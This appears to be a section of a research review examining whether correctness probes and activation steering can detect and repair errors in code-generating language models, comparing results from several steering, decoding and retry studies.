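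Yan and Yao chose the settings in these tables using the test tasks, so they also repeated the selection on separate examples. For unsafe deserialization this gave the same settings, so selecting on the test tasks doesn't explain the gain there. They report that random directions and random heads didn't reduce security flaws, but they give no such control for correctness.

Lucchetti and Guha (2025), in *Understanding How CodeLLMs (Mis)Predict Types with Activation Steering*, studied an even narrower kind of error. Types are labels such as "string" or "list" that programmers attach to variables, and models often predict them wrongly in unfamiliar programs. Steering corrected such predictions in Python and TypeScript across five models. Correcting a type is a much smaller change than correcting a whole program, because the model only has to change a short label, not the program's logic.

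### A negative result with random controls

In *A Heckler in the Hidden State*, Miglani, Chadha and colleagues (2026) tested steering on DiffuCoder-7B, a diffusion language model. Such a model starts with masked positions and fills them in over several steps, rather than writing from left to right. Many parts of the program can therefore still change while a correctness signal is already present, which should make the model a good candidate for steering.

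The team first checked what their direction measures. They planted small bugs in programs, for instance by replacing `<` with `<=`, and compared passing and failing versions with the same kind of edit. The direction's within-problem AUC was 0.670 on 392 altered MBPP+ programs and 0.692 on 334 from HumanEval+. As with the mutants of Ribeiro and colleagues, broad differences in style can't explain these scores.

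The direction carries information about correctness, but no more than the model's token probabilities do. On DiffuCoder's own attempts, the probe had an AUC of 0.842, against 0.838 for a confidence measure based on how evenly the model spreads its probabilities over possible tokens. This comparison covers only 19 problems, and the team picked the best layer on the same data. For Qwen2.5-Coder, which writes from left to right, output confidence had the higher AUC, at 0.703 against 0.677 for the probe.

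For the steering test, they added the direction to the activations of the program's tokens and compared it with ten random directions of the same length:

| Intervention | pass@1 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.433 |
| Random directions (average) | 0.429 |
| Toward passing | 0.388 |
| Toward failing | 0.298 |

Pushing the activations toward failing lowered the result by 13.5 percentage points, so the model does respond to the correctness direction. But pushing toward passing also lowered it, by 4.5 points. The size of the push doesn't explain that loss, because pushes of the same size in random directions barely changed the result.

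A follow-up with 30 tasks tried to rescue the method. In one variant, the team steered only the positions that were still masked, which leaves finished code alone. In another, they replaced the probe direction with a learned one, tuned to make eight reference solutions more probable. The strength was 0.4 times the average length of the activations:

| Direction | Positions | Solved when added | Solved when subtracted |
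|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 15 of 30 | |
| Probe | All | 14 | 5 |
| Probe | Masked only | 15 | 10 |
| Random | All | 15 | 14 |
| Random | Masked only | 16 | not tested |
| Learned | All | 5 | 15 |
| Learned | Masked only | 7 | not tested |

Only a random direction beat the unsteered model, and only by one task. The learned direction performed worst: only 9 programs compiled, compared with 26 without steering. Tuning a vector on the text of correct solutions evidently doesn't make the model write correct code.

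The follow-up's thirty tasks are enough to show the large losses but could easily miss a gain of several percentage points. It also tested only one steering strength. Small differences in the larger experiment may be noise, because repeated runs of the unsteered model didn't always solve the same number of tasks.

*CorrSteer* (Cho, Wu and Koshiyama, 2025) steers with SAE features whose activity correlates with correct answers, but none of its eight benchmarks involves writing programs to pass tests. The closest is GSM8K, a set of math problems in which a wrong step can also spoil the result. Gemma-2-2B solved 54.4 percent of these problems without steering, 53.6 percent with one steered feature, and an average of 40.3 percent with one steered feature in each layer, though this last figure varied greatly between runs.

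### Why the results may differ

Part of the disagreement may come from how the researchers chose their settings. Tahimic and Cheng chose the steering strength that fixed the most programs, regardless of how many it broke. Choosing by pass@1 would have favored weaker steering or, at worst, none. The follow-up by Miglani and colleagues tested only one fairly high strength, so a lower one might have done better. The ICML gains, in contrast, may be the best results from many settings.

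The studies also built their vectors differently. Tahimic and Cheng used a single SAE feature chosen before the model had written anything, and Miglani and colleagues averaged activations over whole programs. Yan and Yao built a separate correctness direction for each security flaw, so the examples behind each direction resembled the tasks it was tested on. Their largest gain came on tasks that all involve loading stored data, where many failing programs may need a similar fix. Failing programs in a mixed benchmark such as MBPP+ need many different repairs, which are harder to produce with one direction.

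Another possibility is that steering improves the form of the answer more than its logic. A small model can fail a task by adding stray text or stopping too early, and a vector that promotes well-formed code would then raise pass@1. Tahimic and Cheng's steering feature mainly promotes spaces, tabs and comment signs. Better form could account for some of the gain in the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. Counting how many programs compile before and after steering, as Miglani and colleagues did, would help test this explanation.

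Finally, Miglani and colleagues steered only DiffuCoder, a diffusion model, although they also applied a probe to Qwen2.5-Coder, the family with the reported ICML gains. Steering a diffusion model applies the vector again at every step, while the program is still changing. The same direction might act differently in a model that writes each token once.

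## Why can a signal predict errors and still fail to correct them?

In the DiffuCoder experiment, a direction that could tell a program from a slightly broken copy of itself made the model's code worse when added to the activations. Four explanations could account for this. For the odd-position loop, which starts at 1 instead of 0, they look like this:

- One label covers many faults. Some failing programs start a loop in the wrong place and others misread the task. Each needs its own repair, and one vector can't make them all.
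- The probe reads a consequence of the failure. Once the model has written the 1, its activations register a mismatch with the task. Changing that reading doesn't change the 1.
- Later layers undo the edit. The added vector would have led to a 0, but the layers after it cancel the change before the model chooses a token.
- Working and failing programs separate along one direction, while behavior changes along another. Pushing activations toward the "working" side then does little to make a 0 more likely.

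More than one of these explanations can be true at once, and they all assume that the model is able to write a working program. Steering adds no outside information, so it depends on the model already having the right knowledge, as *HACK* (2025) points out for factual questions. If a task is beyond the model, a probe can correctly predict the failure, but no steering vector will prevent it.

Most of the evidence comes from studies of arithmetic, math problems, trivia, questions about invented places and clinical triage. None of those studies had a model write code.

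### An arithmetic game with dead ends

The cleanest test uses a model with 3 million parameters, small enough to examine at every layer and attention head. In *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026) trained this model on an arithmetic game called ChainSearch. The model receives six numbers and a target between 100 and 999, and tries to reach the target by combining the numbers with the four basic operations, writing out every step. When it gives up on an attempt, it writes BACK and returns to an earlier set of numbers. Its final answer is an expression that should equal the target.

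A step can be legal and still wrong, as in a smaller, invented puzzle with the numbers 2, 3 and 10 and a target of 50. Adding 2 and 3 leaves 5 and 10, which multiply to 50. Multiplying 2 and 3 leaves 6 and 10, which can't make 50, so the model has to go back. Nwadike and colleagues labeled each step by whether the target was still reachable, and each attempt by whether the final expression was correct.

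The reachability labels may contain errors. The paper's example of a dead end has the numbers 3, 10, 10, 50 and 450 and the target 425, but 450 − (3 × 10 − 50 ÷ 10) = 425, so the target is reachable. The final-answer labels don't have this problem, because checking a final answer only requires evaluating the expression.

After training, the model solved 71 percent of the puzzles. Probes predicted the final result better than chance early in an attempt, and their AUC rose to about 0.94 by the end, but by then the text often shows whether the model has reached the target. Each puzzle also contributed only one attempt, so the probes could have relied on differences in difficulty between puzzles.

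The team took directions from the probes' weights and from differences between mean activations. They also used direct optimization, which freezes the model and adjusts a vector until adding it makes correct final expressions as likely as possible. This method doesn't sort activations into correct and incorrect, so it could find a direction that controls the output but that a probe would miss.

They then added the directions and had the model attempt each puzzle again. The table shows how final answers changed on 256 puzzles when they steered attention heads:

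| Direction | Wrong answers fixed | Correct answers broken |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 5 | 4 |
| Direct optimization | 5 | 3 |
| Probe, all 22 heads | 3 | 7 |

No setting in this comparison fixed more than five of the 256 puzzles. At the model's usual success rate, about 74 would fail without steering, so five is about 7 percent of the expected failures. Steering at more points in the attempt changed more answers, but mostly for the worse. Heads picked at random did about as well as heads picked for how well they separated the classes. The vectors did change the length of the model's attempts and how often it backtracked.

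Two details weaken the result. The team compared steering strengths on only 16 puzzles per setting, of which about five would fail without steering, so they could easily have missed a helpful strength. Direct optimization also kept the text of the model's search fixed and only made the final expression more likely. After a failed search, this rewards writing the right expression below the wrong steps instead of searching better. The vector that Miglani and colleagues tuned on reference solutions had a similar weakness.

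Even so, the result fits the "many faults" explanation well. The puzzles are all of one kind, but the helpful step is to add 2 and 3 in one puzzle and to multiply 10 and 50 in another. A single vector used for every puzzle can't specify which step is needed. It could help only by strengthening a general tendency, such as checking each step, which the model may not have. If the only problem were that the probe's direction differs from the controlling one, direct optimization should have done clearly better than the probe.

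### Cause or consequence

A signal can predict an error and still fail to correct it partly because the signal may appear only after the mistake. If two attempts at a task share their first 40 tokens, their activations up to that point are identical, because the model computes them from the same text. A signal that separates the two attempts can appear only after the texts diverge. If the odd-position loop and a correct program first differ at the mistaken 1, any signal that distinguishes them comes after the mistake. The signal can come before the mistake only if the texts diverged earlier, for instance because the model began with a different plan.

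*Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Yuan, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested a probe on solutions to math problems. After the first step of a solution by Qwen2.5-3B, the probe predicted whether the final answer would be right with an AUC of 0.79, compared with 0.59 for a classifier given only the words. These AUCs compare solutions to different problems. For problems a model sometimes solved, the gap in probe scores between its wrong and correct full solutions corresponds to a within-problem AUC of about 0.65 for Qwen2.5-3B and about 0.54 for Qwen2.5-14B, assuming normally distributed scores.

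They then tried to remove the error signal. With w as the probe's direction, scaled to length 1, they replaced each activation h with

h − α (h · w) w

An α of 1 removes the component along w, and larger values reverse it. For the 3B model, accuracy was 53 percent without steering, 55 to 56 percent for α up to 5, and 47 percent at α = 8. The 7B model's accuracy rose from 60 to 64 percent at α = 8. Choosing among several solutions by probe score did worse than taking the most common answer, and telling the model to retry lowered accuracy by 3 points.

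Yuan and colleagues conclude that the signal is diagnostic but not causal. Their main evidence is an experiment that mixed activations from a correct solution into a new attempt. An equal mix lowered the 3B model's accuracy from 65 percent to zero. But two solutions usually have different words at the same position, so mixing their activations would produce nonsense whether or not the error signal has a causal role. In the same experiment, subtracting the error direction raised the 7B model's accuracy from 33 to 47 percent. These figures fit 5 and 7 of 15 problems, which is too few to establish a gain or to show that the direction has no effect.

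A more direct test is to remove the signal and check whether the output changes. Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) ran this test in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, using questions about invented places, such as what the capital of "Norlandia" is. From layer 5 on, a probe on Gemma-2-2B's activations separated invented names from real ones with an AUC of 1.000, yet the model made up an answer about 70 percent of the time. Removing the component along one detection direction left the model's next-token prediction almost unchanged, so the model wasn't relying on that component to choose the token. It may have used the same information along another direction, because the team found two nearly perpendicular detection directions.

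A signal that comes before the error can also be a poor target for steering. Probes on the prompt mostly seem to detect how hard a task is, and changing the activation that represents difficulty would not make the task easier.

### Do later layers undo the edit?

Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, tested Qwen 2.5 7B on clinical triage, where a model reads case descriptions and should flag patients who need urgent care. Of the 400 cases, 144 were hazardous. The model flagged 65 of those, while a probe separated hazardous from harmless cases with an AUC of 0.982. Part of the probe's score may come from how the team assembled the data. A doctor wrote half the cases, and 66 percent of those were hazardous, compared with 6 percent of the other half, which were real patient messages. A probe that only recognized which half a case came from would have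 an AUC of 0.83.

Basu and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on layer 14 and found 3,695 features associated with hazards. They then held the top 20 features at the levels typical of correctly flagged cases, but this changed none of the model's decisions on the hazardous cases. They suggest that later layers compensated for the edit. An edit too small to matter or a software fault would give the same result.

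Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026), in *Detection Without Correction*, report a similar null result on trivia. They tested seven models with 117 million to 7 billion parameters on 500 questions, adding a direction at one layer and only at the last token of the prompt. Steering corrected no wrong answers in any model at any of the six strengths tested. Any edit that noticeably changes the answers should fix a few by luck, so this one may have had little effect on the output. The signal was also modest, with best probe AUCs of 0.58 to 0.73, and output confidence predicted errors better than the probes in all five models with at least 410 million parameters.

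There is better evidence that later layers can spoil a correct result. When Chen and colleagues had Qwen2.5-Coder-7B predict the output of short programs, an activation partway through the model sometimes held the correct digit in a usable form, but the model still gave a wrong answer. Copying that activation into a later layer restored the correct answer in 47.8 percent of these cases. The proportion of such failures rose from 25 to 48 percent when the programs had four arithmetic steps instead of two.

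This intervention can't be used to repair errors, because choosing which activation to copy requires knowing the right answer. It also differs from adding a correctness direction, because the copied activation contains the answer itself, such as a 7. A general signal that something is wrong wouldn't determine which digit the later layers should produce.

A model can also undo steering in the text it writes. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) describes how Llama-3.3-70B, when steered off topic, sometimes stops and restarts its answer. This happened in 2 to 3 percent of steered answers. When the researchers gave the unsteered model the beginning of an off-topic answer, it corrected itself more often, in 7 to 13.5 percent of cases. The off-topic text was enough to trigger the correction, so the model didn't need to detect the steering vector.

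In the code experiments, later layers clearly did not cancel every edit, since the correctness direction changed DiffuCoder's pass rate far more than random pushes did. Basu and colleagues also changed their model's output by subtracting the mean activation for missed hazards from the mean for detected hazards and adding the difference at layer 23. At the highest strength, this fixed 19 of 79 misses and broke 4 of 65 correct detections.

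That gain may be smaller than it looks. The team identified alarms by keywords, and better keywords raised the unsteered model's detection rate from 45 to 73 percent, so some of the 19 fixes may only be changes in wording. The count also leaves out the harmless cases, where steering could have caused false alarms. A random vector did worse at half the strength, but the team didn't test one at full strength.

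### When reading and steering need different directions

For a small push, a simple formula gives the effect of steering on the next token. Let g be the gradient of the right token's log-probability, meaning the direction in activation space that raises it fastest. Adding αv to the activation changes the log-probability by about

α (g · v) = α |g| |v| cos θ

where θ is the angle between v and g. A probe's direction can separate the classes perfectly and still have a cos θ near zero. With a cosine of 0.12, the push has to be about eight times as long as a push along g, and almost all of it goes into changes that don't help and may do damage.

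When one label covers many faults, each failing program has its own gradient g in the formula. Suppose 100 programs need unrelated repairs, and their gradients are equally long and at right angles to one another. The single vector that helps them all equally has only a tenth (1/√100) of the effect on each program that a tailored vector of the same length would have.

Galeone and colleagues used a model's output weights to build one direction for detecting invented places and another for refusing to answer, based on words such as "Unfortunately" for detection and "cannot" for refusal. In Gemma, the two directions had a cosine of 0.12, while unrelated directions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. The other three models had values up to 0.20. A detection direction built from activations had a cosine of −0.06 with the refusal direction, and adding it made the model invent more answers.

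Rotating the word-based detection direction 15 degrees toward refusal seemed to close much of the gap, but a preliminary test with 20 invented places suggests that the rotation itself added little. With the rotated direction, refusals rose from 40 to 73 percent on obviously invented names and from 13 to 60 percent on more plausible ones, with one wrongful refusal in 55 real questions. In the preliminary test, the model refused 60 percent of the questions without steering, 85 percent with the unrotated detection direction and 90 percent with the rotated one. The claim that detection directions fail to control the model therefore applies mainly to the one built from activations.

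For code, Yan and Yao measured how well a probe on each attention head's output in Llama-3.1-8B separated secure from vulnerable programs. For the 256 heads with the best probes, they then measured how much switching off each head changed the model's preference for the secure program. The two rankings were almost unrelated, with correlations between −0.07 and 0.02. For each security flaw, the most influential head ranked between 64th and 249th by probe accuracy. The correlations are somewhat misleading because they use the sign of the effect, so heads that strongly promote secure code could cancel out heads that strongly promote vulnerable code.

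Choosing heads by their influence made steering stronger but not better overall. With a safety direction alone, steering the influential heads reduced the share of programs with a detected flaw by an average of 21 percentage points, compared with 9 points for heads chosen by probe accuracy. But the share of working programs fell by 6 points with the influential heads and rose by 6 points with the others. A combined score, the share of working programs multiplied by the share without a detected flaw, rose by an average of 9.8 points for both choices. Steering that had more control over safety evidently also interfered with whether the programs worked.

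### Narrow targets in code

If steering fails mainly because faults vary so much, it should work better when the faults are alike. Incorrect type annotations are a very narrow kind of coding error, and Lucchetti and Guha's steering did correct them. But Python ignores type annotations when a program runs, so correcting them normally doesn't affect whether the program passes its tests.

Wendlinger, Kowatsch and colleagues (2026) addressed a broader target, security flaws, in *Security-by-Design for LLM-Based Code Generation*. They built a security direction from 50 pairs of code snippets. Each prompt showed a secure and an insecure version as options A and B, and the direction was the average difference between activations on the two answer letters. Adding it to Llama-3.1-8B at layers 13 to 15 often switched the model's choice from the insecure option to the secure one. Subtracting it switched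 more choices the other way, so the model was again easier to steer toward the worse option.

Wendlinger and colleagues also steered the model while it wrote programs, and report better results than earlier methods on several secure-coding benchmarks, without a loss of functional correctness. In their main example, steering away from security produces a database command open to attack, and steering toward it produces a safe one. But steering also changed the number of values the command inserts into a table, which is three in the unsafe command and four in the safe one. Neither command names the columns, so the number of values has to match the number of columns in the table, and at most one of the two commands can work.

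Their measurements also suggest why security and correctness can change independently. They built a correctness direction by planting subtle bugs in HumanEval solutions and compared it with the security direction. The cosine between the two was 0.02 for Llama 3.1 and 0.09 for Llama 2, so steering these models toward security is almost unrelated to correctness. For three models trained specifically on code, the cosine was between 0.19 and 0.44.

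The most useful data on variety come from Yan and Yao, who had GPT-4.1 help sort their training pairs by what distinguishes the secure program from the vulnerable one. The table shows the share of Llama's programs with a detected flaw:

| Security flaw | No steering | Safety direction | Safety and correctness directions | Most common repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe deserialization | 64.7% | 19.6% | 0.0% | Replace a dangerous function, usually the same one |
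| Cross-site scripting | 54.9% | 17.6% | 3.9% | Add a check |
| Code injection | 51.0% | 33.3% | 37.2% | Replace one of various dangerous functions |
| Path traversal | 32.9% | 27.1% | 30.0% | Unclear |
| Improper certificate validation | 5.9% | 7.8% | 7.8% | Unclear |

The safety direction worked best where most pairs share one repair. The code injection row is the most informative. Its repairs are also replacements, but they involve a wider range of functions, and steering helped less. The "many faults" explanation predicts this pattern. However, five flaws are a small sample, and the certificate validation result is weak evidence because only 3 of 51 programs had the flaw to begin with.

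A program that does nothing useful can be free of detected flaws, so these reductions matter only if the code still works. With both directions, the share of working programs rose by an average of 7.5 percentage points in GPT-4.1's evaluation, but it fell for path traversal and cross-site scripting.

### The case for a coherent direction

The ICML 2026 paper concludes, more optimistically, that a direction separating passing from failing programs can also control the code, provided it is geometrically coherent. Its reported gains in pass@1 on MBPP+ are evidence that correctness directions can sometimes help. Galeone and colleagues found a clear case of such control in formatting rather than programming logic. Gemma normally wraps JSON, a data format, in extra marks that show where code begins and ends. A single direction detected this behavior, and adding that direction stopped the behavior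 on every query, while none of 100 random directions had any effect.

The JSON case has an advantage because the team built the direction from the output weights of the two tokens the model was choosing between. The repair is also the same every time. Likewise, the same refusal works for every invented place, whereas a failing program usually needs a change specific to its task.

Coherence could still matter for code. If the activation differences between passing and failing programs all point the same way, they may reflect something that helps on many tasks, such as well-formed output. But the programs may still need different changes. Galeone and colleagues found that the angle between directions doesn't predict control. Even for JSON, a detection direction built from activations was nearly perpendicular to the direction that worked. Sorting the programs that steering fixes by type of repair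 would show whether the ICML gains come from one common improvement or many different ones.

### An experiment to separate the explanations

A decisive experiment would need failing programs with known repairs, on tasks the model can sometimes solve. Klassert's minimal repairs would work, and the place to intervene is the first token where the failing and repaired versions differ. In the odd-position loop, that token is the 1.

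Just before that token, one can calculate the gradient g for writing 0 instead of 1, and do the same for several hundred other programs. One would then compare the gradients with each other and with the probe's direction, and add different vectors at the same place. The explanations predict different results:

| Explanation | What the measurements would show | What would fix the programs |
|---|---|---|
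| Many faults | The gradients point in different directions | A vector for each program or type of fault, but no shared vector |
| Consequence of failure | The probe's score drops only after the wrong token | Replacing the token, but not steering along the probe's direction |
| Later layers undo the edit | The change shrinks from layer to layer | Adding the vector again at later layers |
| Different directions | The gradients agree with each other but not with the probe's direction | The average gradient |

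A steering vector tailored to one program uses the known repair, so it shows only that steering can fix that program. Vectors shared across programs should be built from one set of tasks and tested on another, with random vectors of the same length as a control. The model should also write the rest of each program itself, since a correct first token doesn't guarantee a working program.

The test also needs enough tasks to detect a small gain. Suppose steering fixes a failing program on 6 percent of all tasks and breaks a working one on 3 percent, a net gain of 3 points. A test needs nearly 800 tasks to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that gain, while Nwadike and colleagues used 256 or 512 puzzles per setting.

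## Can the signal guide decoding or trigger a second attempt?

A system can use the signal only to decide when to intervene and leave the repair to the model, which then compares several continuations, reasons about the next line or writes the program again. The signal therefore has to do less than a steering vector, which must supply the repair itself. But this approach helps only if the model's second attempt is better than its first.

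### The control loop

Systems of this kind repeat the same few steps:

1. Read a signal at a set point, such as every token, the start of each line or the end of the program.
2. Compare it with a threshold. If it stays below, let the model continue.
3. If it passes the threshold, look a few tokens ahead, sample a new program, return to an earlier line or ask for a repair.
4. Accept the result, or repeat the steps until the signal falls or the budget runs out.

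A probe reads the signal from activations. The best-known methods for code use the model's token probabilities instead, usually their entropy:

H = −Σ p_i log p_i

Here p_i is the probability of token i, and H is zero when the model puts all the probability on one token. Suppose the model gives 0 and 1 a probability of 0.5 each as the starting point of the odd-position loop. The entropy is then 0.69, using natural logarithms. If the model instead gives the mistaken 1 a probability of 0.95 and 0 a probability of 0.05, the entropy is only 0.20, and the alarm probably won't go off. A probe can do better here only if the activations contain information about the mistake that the probabilities don't.

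Compilers and tests are a third source of alarms. *Verifiers in the Loop* (2026) describes a system for translating programs from one language to another. The system runs such checks after each finished statement, block or function and can go back when one fails.

### Pausing at uncertain tokens

*AdaDec* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2025) first compares 46 failing HumanEval programs by DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B with the reference solutions to find where they go wrong. It marks the first structural difference in each, such as a `return` where the reference starts a loop. The better token was often the model's second or third choice. The median entropy at these points was 1.26, compared with 0.03 at all other tokens. But 40 of the 46 points were at the start of a line, where code can often continue in several valid ways, while most other tokens are inside lines. Part of the difference may come from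 the position rather than the error.

The decoding method AdaDec checks the entropy before every token. If it is below the model's threshold, the model writes its most likely token as usual. Otherwise, AdaDec takes the three most likely tokens, has the model extend each by five more tokens, and averages the log-probabilities in each continuation. It then keeps the token whose continuation has the highest average.

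To set the threshold, the team had each model predict BigCodeBench reference solutions token by token, then fitted a logistic regression to predict from the entropy whether the model's first choice matched the reference. Based on its precision and recall, the threshold for DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B flags about 36 percent of the mismatches and 2 percent of the matches.

The table shows the average change in pass@1 for nine models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, compared with always writing the most likely token (greedy decoding). Beam search keeps the three best partial programs at every token, so it controls for the benefit of simply considering more options:

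| Benchmark | Beam search | AdaDec |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+ | +3.1 points | +3.6 points |
| MBPP+ | +4.0 points | +7.6 points |
| DevEval | +1.5 points | +4.5 points |

AdaDec paused at fewer than 7 percent of tokens on average. On HumanEval+ it added 0.75 seconds per task, compared with 7.35 for beam search.

Qwen3-0.6B gained the most, rising 20.9 points on MBPP+, from 9.5 to 30.4 percent. On that benchmark, the four Qwen3 models gained an average of 13.7 points and the five models trained for code gained an average of 2.7. The Qwen3 models seem to do poorly with greedy decoding, since the 8B version solved fewer tasks with it than the 4B version did. He and colleagues note that greedy decoding can lead to repetitive loops and rambling text, so some of the gain may come from avoiding these rather than from better logic. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, the strongest model, solved five more tasks on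 HumanEval+ and four more on MBPP+.

AdaDec would probably miss the odd-position loop. Assuming natural logarithms, two equally likely tokens give an entropy of 0.69, which is below the threshold for eight of the nine models. Even if AdaDec paused, it would rank the continuations by the model's probabilities, and CodeLlama gave the whole wrong program a higher probability than the correct one.

### Reasoning before an uncertain line

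*Uncertainty-Guided Chain-of-Thought for Code Generation with LLMs* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduces UnCert-CoT, a method that triggers written reasoning (chain of thought) when the model is too uncertain about the next line of code. It measures uncertainty only at the first token after each line's indentation, using either entropy or the gap in probability between the two most likely tokens. When uncertainty is too high, the model writes several short pieces of reasoning, each followed by a candidate for the line. The method keeps the candidate with the largest average gap across its tokens.

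The table gives pass rates for the better of the two measures. MHPP is a set of 210 harder Python problems:

| Model | HumanEval | MHPP |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 48.1% → 56.1% | 24.7% → 26.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 59.1% → 59.8% | 32.9% → 33.8% |
| CodeLlama 13B | 42.6% → 47.6% | 16.2% → 19.0% |

The abstract's gain of 6.1 percent on MHPP is the relative increase from 24.7 to 26.2 percent, or three more tasks. With Qwen2.5-Coder, the method solved one more HumanEval task and two more MHPP tasks. With DeepSeek-Coder, it solved 13 more HumanEval tasks than greedy decoding, but a simpler method that plans the program before writing it already reached 54.2 percent.

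The results show why a threshold is useful. When DeepSeek-Coder reasoned before every program, its HumanEval pass rate fell from 48.1 to 40.8 percent. UnCert-CoT also did worse than no intervention when the threshold was below 0.1, which made the model reason at too many lines. Zhu et al. compared thresholds on the same two benchmarks, so the best settings may not carry over to other tasks. He et al. left UnCert-CoT out of their comparison because they found no official implementation and its paper omits details needed to reproduce it.

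### When a probe orders the second attempt

Rakasi, Lalwani and colleagues (2026), in *When Uncertainty Isn't Enough*, tested on code whether a signal from activations can trigger a useful retry. Their models were Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B and DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B. They first correlated five measures with whether a program passed its HumanEval tests. A good uncertainty measure should have a strongly negative correlation, and a good measure of confidence a strongly positive one:

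| Measure | Llama | Qwen | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean token entropy | −0.42 | −0.23 | −0.22 |
| Stated confidence | −0.33 | −0.09 | −0.11 |
| Entropy across differently worded prompts | −0.63 | −0.48 | 0.02 |
| Semantic entropy probe | −0.20 | −0.48 | −0.42 |
| "P(True)" | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.30 |

"P(True)" here is the share of several sampled programs that pass the tests, not the model's own verdict on its program. Its high correlation is therefore unsurprising, and it can't be computed without tests. The low value for DeepSeek may come from a different model, because the paper's chart for this measure shows DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which solved only 6 of 100 tasks.

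The probe is a small neural network trained to predict from the activations whether semantic entropy is high or low, so it wasn't trained to predict correctness either. To calculate semantic entropy, one samples several programs for a task, groups those that behave the same way and takes the entropy over the groups. If nearly all of a model's attempts at the odd-elements task start at position 1, they mostly behave the same way, so the semantic entropy is low and even a perfect probe wouldn't flag them.

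Rakasi and colleagues used the probe in three ways. In the first, they scored the finished program and, if the score was above the threshold, had the model sample new programs until one scored below it, up to five attempts. In the second, they applied the probe to the model's activations before it wrote the program and switched uncertain tasks to an adaptive decoding method modeled on AdaDec. The third worked like the first, except that resampling continued until a program passed the tests, again up to five attempts.

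All the accuracy changes on HumanEval are multiples of 3.23 percentage points, which is one task in 31, and a table caption confirms that the test set had 31 tasks. The published pass rates correspond to these numbers of solved tasks:

| Model | Benchmark | Greedy program | Resampling on probe's alarm | Adaptive decoding on probe's alarm | Retrying until tests pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | HumanEval (31 tasks) | 12 | 9 | 13 | 14 |
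| Qwen | HumanEval | 25 | 24 | 24 | 27 |
| DeepSeek | HumanEval | 19 | 18 | 17 | 27 |
| Llama | BigCodeBench (155 tasks) | 42 | 37 | 39 | 57 |
| Qwen | BigCodeBench | 46 | 40 | 39 | 58 |
| DeepSeek | BigCodeBench | 28 | 37 | 29 | 59 |

Resampling when the probe raised an alarm lowered pass@1 in five of the six cases. Across the three models, the number of solved tasks fell from 56 to 51 on HumanEval and from 116 to 114 on BigCodeBench. Rakasi and colleagues conclude that weak uncertainty signals are actively harmful as triggers. The data show that this trigger brings no dependable gain, but they are weaker evidence that it does harm.

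The study also lacks a control that picks the same number of programs at random and resamples them. Resampling replaces a greedy program with a sampled one, which may be worse regardless of how good the alarm is. Suppose an alarm flags 30 failing programs and 10 working ones, and a new attempt succeeds 10 percent of the time on the failing programs and 60 percent of the time on the working ones. Retrying then fixes three programs and breaks four, on average. As with the break-even condition for gated steering, retrying helps only if the alarm goes off much more often on failing programs than on working ones.

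The adaptive decoding results on HumanEval don't contradict AdaDec, because AdaDec's average gain of 3.6 points would amount to about one task in 31. The losses on BigCodeBench are harder to dismiss. Adaptive decoding also took 2.8 to 10.1 times as long as greedy decoding on HumanEval.

### What retrying until the tests pass measures

The third policy raised pass@1 by 6 to 26 points on HumanEval and 8 to 20 points on BigCodeBench, and Rakasi and colleagues call it the only reliable method of self-correction. But the policy stops retrying when a program passes "all test cases", and they describe no separate, hidden tests for the final score. After an alarm, a task therefore counts as solved if any of up to five attempts passes. The gain compares up to five attempts with one, and extra attempts raise the success rate even if the model never notices or corrects an error.

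This gain is real for developers who already have a complete test suite, but they don't need an uncertainty signal. Rakasi and colleagues suggest using the signal to decide when running the tests is worthwhile. The third policy, as they describe it, fits this plan, but they don't compare it with testing every program, so the results don't show what the probe's alarm contributes.

### Tests to detect the failure, entropy to locate it

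*Do Uncertainty Signals Help?* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that checks the syntax of the unfinished program and runs a few public tests on it after each line. If a check fails, the system goes back to the line named in the error message and has the model continue from there. If that location is unusable or keeps failing, it goes back to the line with the highest uncertainty instead. A separate set of hidden tests determines only the final score.

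They added the parts one at a time for CodeLlama-7B on HumanEval:

| Variant | pass@1 |
|---|---|
| No intervention | 0.23 |
| Checks without going back | 0.25 |
| Going back, guided by uncertainty only | 0.27 |
| Going back, guided by checks only | 0.33 |
| Going back, guided by checks and uncertainty | 0.39 |

Uncertainty accounts for the rise from 0.33 to 0.39, about ten tasks. But this gain may not show that entropy finds the faulty line. In a separate run, the version guided only by checks went back 72 times per task on average, compared with 13 for the full system, so it apparently often got stuck at the same place. Any rule that goes back further might have freed it, and Wu and colleagues didn't test going back to a random earlier line.

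They also report that the full system beat restarting from scratch for all seven models. But most of these runs used a temperature of 0, at which restarting from the same prompt normally produces the same program. CodeLlama-7B scored 0.23 with restarts, the same as with no intervention. In the separate run, which used a temperature of 0.2 and equal token budgets, restarting solved 23 percent of tasks and the full system solved 41 percent, though restarts still vary little at that temperature.

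A probe could replace entropy in such a system. Klassert proposes a similar two-step approach, in which one score picks out risky programs and line-level scores then show which lines to check. The line ranking worked much better on programs already known to fail, which is the situation after a failed test. But Klassert measured only the ranking and did not have a model rewrite the selected lines.

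### Probes that run during generation

A probe that can interrupt the model has to give usable scores in the middle of an answer, where it may not have been trained. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) trained a correctness probe on the last token of answers to medical questions, then ran it at every token and used it as a gate, steering the model only when the score was low. The probe rated 93 percent of the tokens as more likely wrong than right, so steering was almost always on. Steering without the gate had lowered accuracy by 8 points on 300 questions. The gate removed most of that loss but produced no reliable gain.

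Klassert found that probes for code can carry over from one token position to another, so the problem may be less severe for code. The probe may also react to disturbances that don't affect the program. When Miglani and colleagues added random noise to DiffuCoder's activations, the probe's AUC fell while pass@1 stayed fairly stable. A threshold chosen on undisturbed activations could then cause false alarms.

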